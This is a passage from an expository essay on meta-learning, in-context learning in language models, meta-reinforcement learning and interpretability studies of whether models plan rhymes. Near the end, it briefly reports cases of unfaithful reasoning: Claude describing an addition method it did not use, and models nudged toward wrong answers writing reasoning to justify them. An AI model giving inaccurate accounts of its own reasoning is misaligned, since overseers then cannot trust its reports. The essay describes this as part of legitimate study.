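With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the catalogue. Above a threshold number of tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and could handle tasks from outside the training set. This fits the Bayesian account of meta-learning a little awkwardly, since a perfect Bayesian with a finite list of training tasks would use the catalogue however long it was. The networks generalised because they did not fit their training distribution perfectly. The experiment shows how variety can favour a general rule, but it involved no actions or rewards, so it does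 not show how many mazes are needed to produce a planner.

#### Outside the training range

A procedure can be general within a range and still fail outside it. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 networks of four common types, including LSTMs and transformers. Their outer loop finds good starting weights and learning rates. Unlike the inner loop described so far, theirs adapts the network to a new task by changing its weights in one step of gradient descent.

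Meta-learning the starting weights nearly removed the differences between architectures on new tasks of a familiar kind. In one experiment, the networks had to learn a concept such as "red and striped" from five labelled examples. With random starting weights, their accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and how the objects were encoded. With meta-learned starting weights, it ranged from 82% to 86% after one step.

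Every architecture did much worse when the test tasks fell outside the training range. The networks had to learn functions that give the remainder when a whole number below 100 is divided by a fixed number. They trained on divisors from 1 to 20. For every architecture, the average squared error was below 0.3 on new examples with those divisors and above 50 on divisors from 21 to 40.

In these tests, each architecture did worse after one step from meta-learned weights than after ten steps from random weights. The extra steps slightly favour the random start, but the meta-learned weights had clearly become a handicap. One LSTM kept fitting curves like those from its training, even though the examples showed a different pattern. Part of the explanation may be that a remainder after dividing by 20 or less is never above 19, whereas the test functions went as high as 39.

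Architecture still affected how well learning transferred. When the researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten characters using only ancient alphabets, instead of the full range, a convolutional network's accuracy on new alphabets fell from 95% to 90%, while a transformer's fell from 90% to 55%. Convolution has a built-in assumption that position doesn't matter, which holds for any alphabet. A built-in planner can have a similar advantage, because a correct search procedure works on an unfamiliar maze as long as its model of the maze is right. But if the planner uses a learned model, errors in that model carry over into its plans.

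### Learning when to plan

Designers can also build part of the planner and have the network learn how to use it. Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar did this in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024). They trained a recurrent network to find goals in small mazes that changed between episodes.

At each step, the network can move or call a rollout routine. The routine uses the network's own policy to choose the imagined moves and its learned predictions to work out where they lead. The network then receives the imagined route as an input, which can change what it does next. Rollouts take time that the network could use to move, so calling one before every step would be wasteful.

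The network learned in the outer loop when a rollout was worth the time. It ran more rollouts when the goal was far away, and people playing the same game also paused longer when the goal was far away. An imagined route that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that route, and one that did not reach it made the network less likely to take it. This is good evidence that the network uses predicted consequences to choose its actions.

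The network learned when to call the rollout routine and what to do with the result, but the designers wrote the routine itself, so this doesn't show that planning emerged from nothing. Pinon and colleagues' system has no such control and runs the same number of expansions before every move, whether obvious or difficult. Learned control is probably most useful when planning takes a lot of computation and only some decisions need it.

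### Who designs the learning algorithm?

The success of partly built-in systems fits a more general argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a post from the time of GPT-3, he says he thinks people will design the main learning algorithm of artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves. He thinks an automated search is unlikely to produce AGI the way evolution produced the human brain. A system produced that way might contain reinforcement learning and tree search without its programmers knowing.

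One of his reasons is that automated design suits some programs better than others. An image classifier takes little compute to run and is far too complicated to write by hand, so it makes sense to find it by training. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them. If testing each candidate takes weeks or months, an outer search also gets too little feedback to do more than adjust a few settings.

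This is a strong objection to searching for an algorithm that learns everything about the world from scratch. It is a weaker objection to meta-RL on small tasks, where an episode can last seconds and the outer loop gets feedback from millions of episodes.

Byrnes also argues that the more a trained network already knows at the start of a task, the less it gains from being able to learn. Meta-learning can partly address this problem by changing the relevant facts in every episode, as Alchemy does with its potions. But designers can only do this for facts they know how to vary.

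Byrnes's third argument is that a network that has to build a memory or a sorting routine out of matrix multiplications may run it many times more slowly than ordinary code would. The slowdown depends on the architecture. The Sokoban network's grid-shaped memory suited its learned search well, which partly supports his emphasis on human design.

#### A learning rule found by machine

Byrnes argued that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm and that, as far as he knew, any exceptions in meta-learning had not produced state-of-the-art results. More ambitious attempts already existed. The 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a method for finding a whole update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions.

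Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed this approach on a much larger scale in a paper in *Nature*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the loss function, the formula that determines how an agent's weights should change. Here a second neural network, the meta-network, defines it. If $\theta$ stands for an agent's weights and $\eta$ for the meta-network's, the two processes are roughly

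$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta J(\theta)$$

The agent reduces the loss $L_\eta$ that the meta-network defines. The meta-network then changes in the direction that would have improved the trained agents' performance, as measured by $J$. Many agents share one meta-network while each learns in its own environment. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the update rule is useless at first.

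The researchers found one version of the DiscoRL rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and then used it to train agents in other sets of games. They found a second version using those sets as well as the Atari games, and tested both versions in further environments, including Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more varied training environments.

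This makes Byrnes's claim about state-of-the-art results out of date. His broader point about human design is harder to settle. The meta-network determined what the agents should predict, and some of its predictions were about upcoming large rewards, which nobody had specified. But people still provided gradient descent, the agents' networks and the framework of policies and predictions. Automated discovery can also produce algorithms that people can read. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches, including one in which language models propose the algorithm as readable code.

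DiscoRL's rule changes an agent's weights, whereas agents in the inner loop of RL² or AdA adapt through their memory. A DiscoRL agent trained in a single T-maze with food on the right, then frozen, would keep turning right after the food moved to the left. To adapt, it would need either further weight updates or a memory that it had learned to use across many mazes.

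## Is in-context learning in language models a form of meta-learning?

Language models can learn a task without any change to their weights, although nobody trained them on a series of mazes or bandits. GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that it could do many tasks after reading a few examples in its prompt. On trivia questions, for instance, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

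Brown and colleagues explained in-context learning as meta-learning. Ordinary text contains many small tasks, such as a list of words with their translations or a page of sums. A network that infers the task from the first few lines will predict the remaining lines better. Training on next-token prediction therefore acts as an outer loop that improves the network's ability to use earlier text, and the inner loop runs as the network processes that text. They compared this structure to RL² and to Hochreiter's networks of 2001.

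In-context learning fits the broad definition of meta-learning in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), because next-token training makes the network better at learning from what it reads later. This definition leaves open how much a model learns from its prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately used "meta-learning" both for learning a task from scratch and for recognising one the model already knows.

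### How text differs from a set of mazes

In RL², the experimenters decide where each task begins and ends, and they reset the network's memory between tasks. GPT-3's training sequences were 2,048 tokens long and often held several documents. A special marker separated the documents, but the earlier ones stayed in context, so the model had to learn that text before the marker was irrelevant. Within a document, nothing marks where one task ends and another begins.

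The training signal is also different. GPT-3's training penalized poor predictions, weighted every token equally, and never let the model choose what to read next. It therefore did not reward giving up a good result now for information that would help later. Much of the text comes from people who, like the experts that Ortega and colleagues considered, already know the answer, and their writing contains few examples of accepting a worse result to get information.

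Finally, text is full of human reasoning, including proofs, travel directions and commentary on chess games. A language model can imitate a way of planning from this text, instead of having to discover one as a network that learns from reward does. In this respect it resembles the network that Andreas and colleagues trained on an optimal planner's moves. So if a language model plans, we can't assume that the two-loop structure alone produced the ability.

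### Finding and copying

Researchers understand one mechanism of in-context learning particularly well. Suppose a story introduces a character called Vellin Orsk and later mentions Vellin again. If each name is one token, a transformer can predict the surname as follows:

1. When the model reads "Orsk", an attention head in an early layer copies in information about the token before it. The position of "Orsk" now also records that "Vellin" came first.
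2. When "Vellin" appears again, a head in a later layer searches for a position that records "Vellin" as the previous token.
3. This head finds the position of "Orsk" and attends to it.
4. It copies "Orsk" to its output, which makes "Orsk" a more likely next token.

The second head is called an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because "Orsk" and the second "Vellin" share no information until the first head has run. The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the weights store a procedure for learning pairs.

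Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every language model with more than one layer, most of this improvement appeared abruptly, early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement appeared at that time too. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar jump in small transformers that learned to label items from examples, with accuracy reaching 99.99%.

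Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads, including "fuzzy" ones that match similar rather than identical items, could account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is strongest in small models, where removing these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they called the overall case preliminary and indirect.

Predicting the 500th token well differs from learning a task from examples, however. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in ten-example prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts. If the right answer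 became more likely, that head carried information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the main induction heads substantially reduced accuracy on tasks given by example. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The two kinds are related, though, since many function-vector heads began training as induction heads and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps a model find the more abstract mechanism. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) also distinguishes copying from inferring the task, and finds that a copying circuit forms in a single phase while learning to infer the task takes several.

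The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads may depend on how engineers build the model. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) tested "looped" models, which run the same block of layers more than once, and "grown" models, which start shallow and gain depth by duplicating layers. When they removed the heads that behaved most like induction heads, these models' ability to learn from examples suffered more than a standard model's did, though function-vector heads remained important too.

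### Gradient descent in the prompt

An induction head copies something already in the prompt, so it can't fit a line through some points and predict a value that isn't there. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that transformers solve such problems by running gradient descent in their activations, on a small model that exists only while they process the prompt.

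In their basic setup, each prompt contains $N$ examples of a hidden linear rule, $y_i = W x_i$, and a query $x_q$. The rule changes from prompt to prompt. Someone fitting $W$ by gradient descent would try to reduce the average squared error:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat{y}_q = \Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

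The prediction on the right has the form of linear attention, the simplified kind that Liang and Lai also used. An attention layer scores each earlier item against the query, then adds up the items' contents, weighted by those scores. Here the score is $x_i^\top x_q$ and the content is $y_i$.

For example, suppose the prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the value at 3. The scores are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$. With $\eta = 0.4$ and two examples, the layer multiplies this sum by $0.4 / 2 = 0.2$ and predicts 6, which is correct. The layer has in effect learned a slope of 2 without changing any of its weights.

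von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training finds these weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on random problems, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each. The weights matched their construction once they allowed for different matrices that have the same effect. The layer also performed like gradient descent on inputs of a different size from those in training. Deeper networks learned something better than plain gradient descent, with a correction for how steeply the error changes in different directions.

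This is an unusually complete account of a learned inner loop, and von Oswald and colleagues describe the trained networks as mesa-optimisers. But the procedure minimises prediction error on examples it already has. It doesn't generate or compare courses of action, so even a network that matched it exactly would not be planning by doing so.

They suspected that similar mechanisms explain in-context learning in language models, but expected their own results to cover only a limited part of it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that showing some weights can run gradient descent doesn't show that training on text produces such weights. The transformers in the supporting experiments were trained only on the kind of problem they were later tested on.

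Shen and colleagues also compared the construction with LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. At that model's size, two of the constructed matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, whereas the model's actual matrices are much less sparse. Another constructed matrix depends on the number of examples, and it isn't clear how fixed weights would adjust to that. The order of the examples also affected LLaMA-7B's predictions, but it makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all of them.

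The argument about zeros is weaker than it looks, because only the products of certain matrices have to match the construction, and much denser matrices can have the same products. The effect of order is stronger evidence because it rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, though a model could still run another error-correcting procedure that gives some examples more weight. Shen and colleagues also found that reading examples changed LLaMA-7B's outputs differently than training on them with gradient descent did, and concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

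### When the ability appears and fades

A network learns from its context only if the training data makes this worthwhile. In 2022, Chan and colleagues found that it is encouraged by data that is bursty, meaning that an item appears several times close together and then rarely again. A long tail of rare items also helps, as do items whose meaning changes with context. Text has all of these properties. For example, a surname may occur twenty times in one article and never again, so storing it in the weights has little value.

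Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can fade with further training, as the network stores fixed associations in its weights. Kapl and colleagues recently reproduced this with small transformers and pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labelled pictures, then one for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the character to be labelled was always among the eight examples, so the network could either find the label in the sequence or memorise it.

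They measured in-context learning using unfamiliar characters with labels assigned afresh in every sequence, and memorisation by leaving the right character out of the examples. In-context learning rose early in training, then gradually declined as memorisation improved. Looped and grown networks kept more in-context learning than a standard network of the same depth, but memorised less.

When Kapl and colleagues instead reassigned the labels in every training sequence, memorisation no longer worked, and all the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy. The outer loop therefore supports in-context learning as long as the weights can't supply the answer. Adaptation is useful in meta-RL under the same condition, which is why the food has to move between mazes. New names and topics probably help preserve in-context learning in language models, though these experiments don't show how much survives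 very long training.

They also trained three language models on the same 100 billion tokens, the largest with 3 billion weights. The looped and grown models predicted the first few tokens of a text less well than the standard one but improved more as the context got longer. On school mathematics problems with eight worked examples, the grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the standard one. Repeated computation also helped the Sokoban network, but a better score on mathematics could come from many improvements besides planning.

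### Learning a task or recognising it

If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and asks for the translation of a fourth, the examples help the model identify the task, but its knowledge of French must come from training. In Bayesian terms, the examples raise the probability of one known task, so this is latent-state inference. GPT-3's improvement on trivia when given examples may also be latent-state inference, since examples of other questions don't contain the answer to the next one.

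Brown and colleagues thought tasks fell on a spectrum, from those GPT-3 must have learned in training, such as translation, to those it was more likely to learn from the prompt, such as unscrambling words or using made-up ones. Its results varied widely even on these artificial tasks. It recovered about 67% of words that had random symbols inserted between their letters, but only 0.4% of words spelled backwards. Reversal is a simple rule, but it was awkward for GPT-3 to apply because the model processed text in chunks of several letters. These scores are several model generations old, but they show that a rule that is easy to state can still be hard for a particular network to learn in context.

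Function vectors look more like recognition, because a compact code for a task resembles the code that Younger and colleagues' network stored for a familiar function. But a model could also build a new code for an unfamiliar task. Yin and Steinhardt's results can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they used natural-language tasks, many of which could have appeared in the model's training text.

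Reassigned labels provide a clearer test. When Kapl and colleagues showed a network an unfamiliar character with a randomly chosen label, it could get the label only from the sequence, so it had to learn something new to succeed. But it had already been trained on many sequences with the same format. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) makes this point about meta-learning in general, that a problem can be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer loop. The network has already learned the kind of task and has to learn its details, much as a meta-RL agent has learned that one arm of the maze contains food but has to find out which.

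A model can also get better at learning over the course of a single prompt. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 received several regression tasks one after another and did better on the last than on the first. On a single task, it matched or slightly beat a Bayesian method with a standard prior. The researchers think that earlier tasks changed the expectations GPT-3 brought to later ones. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so something like both the inner and outer loops of meta-learning took place within the prompt.

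### Unfamiliar structures in the prompt

To plan in a new environment, a model has to learn how places or events connect. The RegBench test measures a simple version of this ability. It generates strings from a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by moves that each produce a symbol, so each string records a path through the states. The model reads several strings from one automaton that it didn't see in training and predicts which symbols could come next.

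The score is the total variation distance between the network's probabilities $q$ and the correct ones $p$:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |p(s) - q(s)|$$

For example, if "a" and "b" are the only legal symbols, each should have a probability of 0.5. A network that gives 0.7 to "a", 0.2 to "b" and 0.1 to an illegal symbol has a distance of $\frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3$. Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers on this test. After about 15 symbols of the first string, their looped and grown networks predicted symbols from unfamiliar automata better than the standard one did, and the advantage peaked around the fourth string.

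Unlike language models, these networks were trained on automata rather than text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested existing language models on artificial token sequences. The models learned to predict the sequences from the prompt, but when the researchers removed their induction heads, those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

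Induction heads can provide part of a world model. If the prompt records that going right from the junction led to food, a head that matches "junction, right" can predict "food". But each such lookup predicts only one step, so to choose a route from the foot of the T-maze, the model would have to link several lookups and compare where the two arms lead.

A network can predict well without a map of the whole structure. Earlier work on RegBench by Akyürek and colleagues linked success to attention heads that track what came next when the last few symbols appeared earlier. This works well if recent symbols are enough to identify the current state. A harder test would use automata in which the same recent symbols can lead to different states, so the network has to track a longer path.

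Park and colleagues (2025) looked for maps more directly, with a task called graph tracing. The prompt lists the places along a path through an invented network, and each place is named after an ordinary thing. The words are therefore related in one way by pretraining and in another by the prompt, and the researchers studied how these relations compete in the model's activations. If words that are neighbours in the prompt develop similar activations, the model has built something like the map that Fang and Rajan found in their transformer. To test whether the model uses this map, researchers would still need to change it and see whether the model chose a different route.

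### Learning from reward

An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to decide what to find out. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking language models to play bandit games, with past choices and rewards in the prompt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that language models did not explore reliably without substantial help.

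One sign of weak exploration is that the player never chooses the best arm in the second half of a run. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which uses a similar setup, measures the share of runs in which this happens, alongside regret. This share is useful because an average may not distinguish a few runs stuck on a bad arm from slightly worse play in every run.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested newer models and changed the names of the arms. In some games the names pointed to the best arm, and in others they were misleading. These are the results by the ninth turn in a game with three arms, with regret on a scale where 0 is best:

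| Model | Names | Regret | Arms tried, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Helpful | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Misleading | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Helpful | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Misleading | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Helpful | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Misleading | 0.27 | 2.9 |

With helpful names, Qwen3-32B appeared to play perfectly while trying only one arm, so it learned nothing about the others. With misleading names, it usually failed to find the best arm. OLMo did even worse in a version about clothing, where it tried a single arm and had a regret of 1.00. Starting with the arm with the promising name is reasonable, since names in ordinary text usually mean something, but ignoring the rewards that follow is a mistake. Gemini tried nearly every arm and depended much less on the names, so weak exploration isn't common to all current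 models. Stronger systems may behave differently from all three.

#### Training a language model to explore

Jiang and colleagues applied meta-RL directly to a language model, Qwen3-4B. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the record and the reflection stay in its context for the next attempt. The outer loop credits each action with the reward from its own attempt and a discounted share of the reward from later ones:

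$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, usually 0.6, controls how much later attempts count. Counting later attempts can make a worse first attempt worthwhile. Suppose there are two attempts and success is worth 1. A cautious strategy succeeds half the time on each attempt, so it is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. An exploratory strategy succeeds 40% of the time at first, but 90% of the time after a failure because it has learned from it, so it is worth $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.724$. Training on single attempts would favour the cautious strategy.

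The researchers compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts, with the best of the ordinary methods as the baseline:

| Task | Meta-RL, one | Ordinary RL, one | Meta-RL, three | Ordinary RL, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 42.4 | 41.6 | 55.9 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper | 44.1 | 52.0 | 74.4 | 55.1 |
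| Online shopping | 67.8 | 73.4 | 89.1 | 75.2 |

In MineSweeper and shopping, the meta-RL agent did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as in the example. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update, but LaMer took about twice as long because each attempt depends on the one before.

Meta-RL taught the model to write useful reflections on its mistakes. Before this training, the model could already write about its mistakes, but doing so didn't help. When prompted to reflect between attempts, it solved 12.1% of Sokoban levels within three tries, compared with 12.9% without reflection. After meta-RL, an agent that kept only its reflections solved 56.4%, while one that kept only the records of its attempts solved 34.8%.

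These gains don't all come from the same kind of learning. In MineSweeper, each attempt starts from the same position, so an agent can learn where the hidden mines are. A Sokoban board is fully visible, so a failed attempt can only reveal a flaw in the agent's plan. The study measured the agent's success and the variety of its attempts but didn't examine activations, so it doesn't show whether the agent compared plans internally. The model started with everything it had learned from text, whereas the recurrent networks of 2016 started with random weights.

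Other groups have since used similar methods. *MAGE* (2026) describes training against a pool of opponents, with reward based on the final episode, so that exploring in early episodes sacrifices less reward. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) claims substantial improvements on a diverse set of unseen tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested transfer in a text-based household, where the agent trained on jobs such as heating and cleaning objects. On two jobs that were not in its training, it succeeded more often than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 81.0% to 58.1% at cooling objects and by 50.2% to 36.0% at finding and placing two objects. The new jobs took place in the same kind of household and shared many steps with the old ones, so the agent did not have to learn a new set of rules.

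## Do language models plan, and what taught them to?

A success rate can't show whether a language model has a plan before it acts. Rhyming verse is a better test, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the words before it have to lead up to it. A model could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

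### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the difference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's computations using 30 million "features". Few of these are active at once, and many stand for something recognisable, such as a particular word. They could then trace which features had pushed the model towards a given output. Because the imitation is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the original model.

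They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then intervened in several ways:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it, so that the hunger became "a powerful habit".
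- They suppressed both words and injected "green", at one position after another. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The "rabbit" features also promoted "like", the word that sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

This is good evidence that the model represented two candidate endings and that the one it used shaped the line. It is weaker evidence of evaluation, the second of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, because Lindsey and colleagues don't report any comparison of how the two lines would turn out. The first line mentions a carrot, so the model may simply have followed the stronger association.

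They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either their features missed some planned words or the model doesn't always plan. Their traces gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as existence proofs.

### Smaller and open models

Outsiders don't have access to Claude's weights, so most of the follow-up work uses models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) split the claim that models plan into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before that later word. They argue that decoding a future word from the activations isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model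 that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

Their simplest test checks whether a model plans one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" follows it. The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion weights usually got this right, while the two smallest models in the family always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped models that had failed the test.

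Hanna and Ameisen found a different result for couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the rhyme fit the new ending no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen's traces suggest that these models mostly start the second line without a target rhyme, detect that the line is nearly over, and then retrieve the sound they need from the first line.

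In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the activations at the end of a new line. Doing this at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. That isn't very strong evidence of planning, since the change may only alter how the model represents the word it has to rhyme with, and a model that improvised its rhymes would switch too.

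Their other test is more informative. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, they chose the new rhyme at similar rates. So the planned rhyme does influence earlier words in the line, though perhaps not those near its start. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the effect usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

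In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether the line break holds a plan that the model uses. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they studied, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B followed the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, and kept relying on the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan at the line break.

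*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) ran a similar test on models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing everything stored at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention. Jacopin reads this as limiting how far the finding about Claude extends rather than refuting it, which seems right given how much smaller these models are. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 has more than twice as many weights as the Gemma model that passed Ma and Rui's test.

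Rhyme may also be an unusually easy case to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for similar features in code and cooking that found none distinct enough to locate a plan. The models may still plan in those domains, but in a form these tools can't isolate. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion* describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary sentences, and reports that it found a planned "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6. Like a probe, this method reads activations without changing them, so researchers would still need to intervene on the activations to show that the planned word affects the line.

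#### Why predicting the next word might reward this

Nobody trained these models to plan verse, but predicting the next word well can depend on what a later word will be. One of the Anthropic researchers, quoted in a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, gave the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked who studies the stars. A model can't reliably produce "An" rather than "A" unless it has already selected "astronomer".

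The pressure to plan is fairly weak, though, because the model always receives the correct earlier words during this training. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text supplies "an" and the model continues from there, so a bad plan leads to only one poor prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they train on their own output, as in reinforcement learning, and have to continue from their own mistakes.

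### Learning to reason on the page

A language model can also plan in writing. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, each word becomes part of its input. The text then serves as a memory, and the model can use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one by writing more.

The best-documented account of training this ability is DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary model trained on text and received no worked examples of long reasoning. They gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer. (It also gave some reward for the right format.) If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the training signal is

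$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every word of a correct attempt more likely, including any wrong steps that the model later abandoned.

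This is how a reward for answers can teach a model to check its work. Say that a model's first approach succeeds 40% of the time. If it learns to check, catches 80% of its errors without rejecting any right answers, and then tries once more with the same chance of success, it gets

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.59$$

A model can learn to backtrack without being told to, as long as it sometimes does so by chance and this raises its success rate. R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training, with more rechecking and more changes of approach. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. R1's training added several stages, beginning with a few thousand selected examples of readable reasoning.

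A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but it may not record what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Maar and colleagues cite research in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote reasoning to justify it. In such cases, the model probably arrived at the answer first and then wrote steps leading up to it, as a line of verse leads up to a rhyme.

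### Is this meta-reinforcement learning?

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), Qu and colleagues propose that training a language model to reason with reinforcement learning is a form of meta-learning. Each problem is a task, and the model makes a series of attempts at it. The reasoning text carries what the model learned from one attempt to the next, as the hidden state does in RL². The outer loop changes the weights so that later attempts make good use of earlier ones.

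Their method follows from this. An ordinary reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish useful attempts from wasted ones. Qu and colleagues therefore estimate $p_j$, the chance that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop after attempt $j$, and add a bonus for progress:

$$b_j = \alpha\,(p_j - p_{j-1})$$

An attempt that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.6 receives $0.4\alpha$, and one that makes no progress receives nothing. LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, has a similar aim and credits early attempts with some of the reward from later ones.

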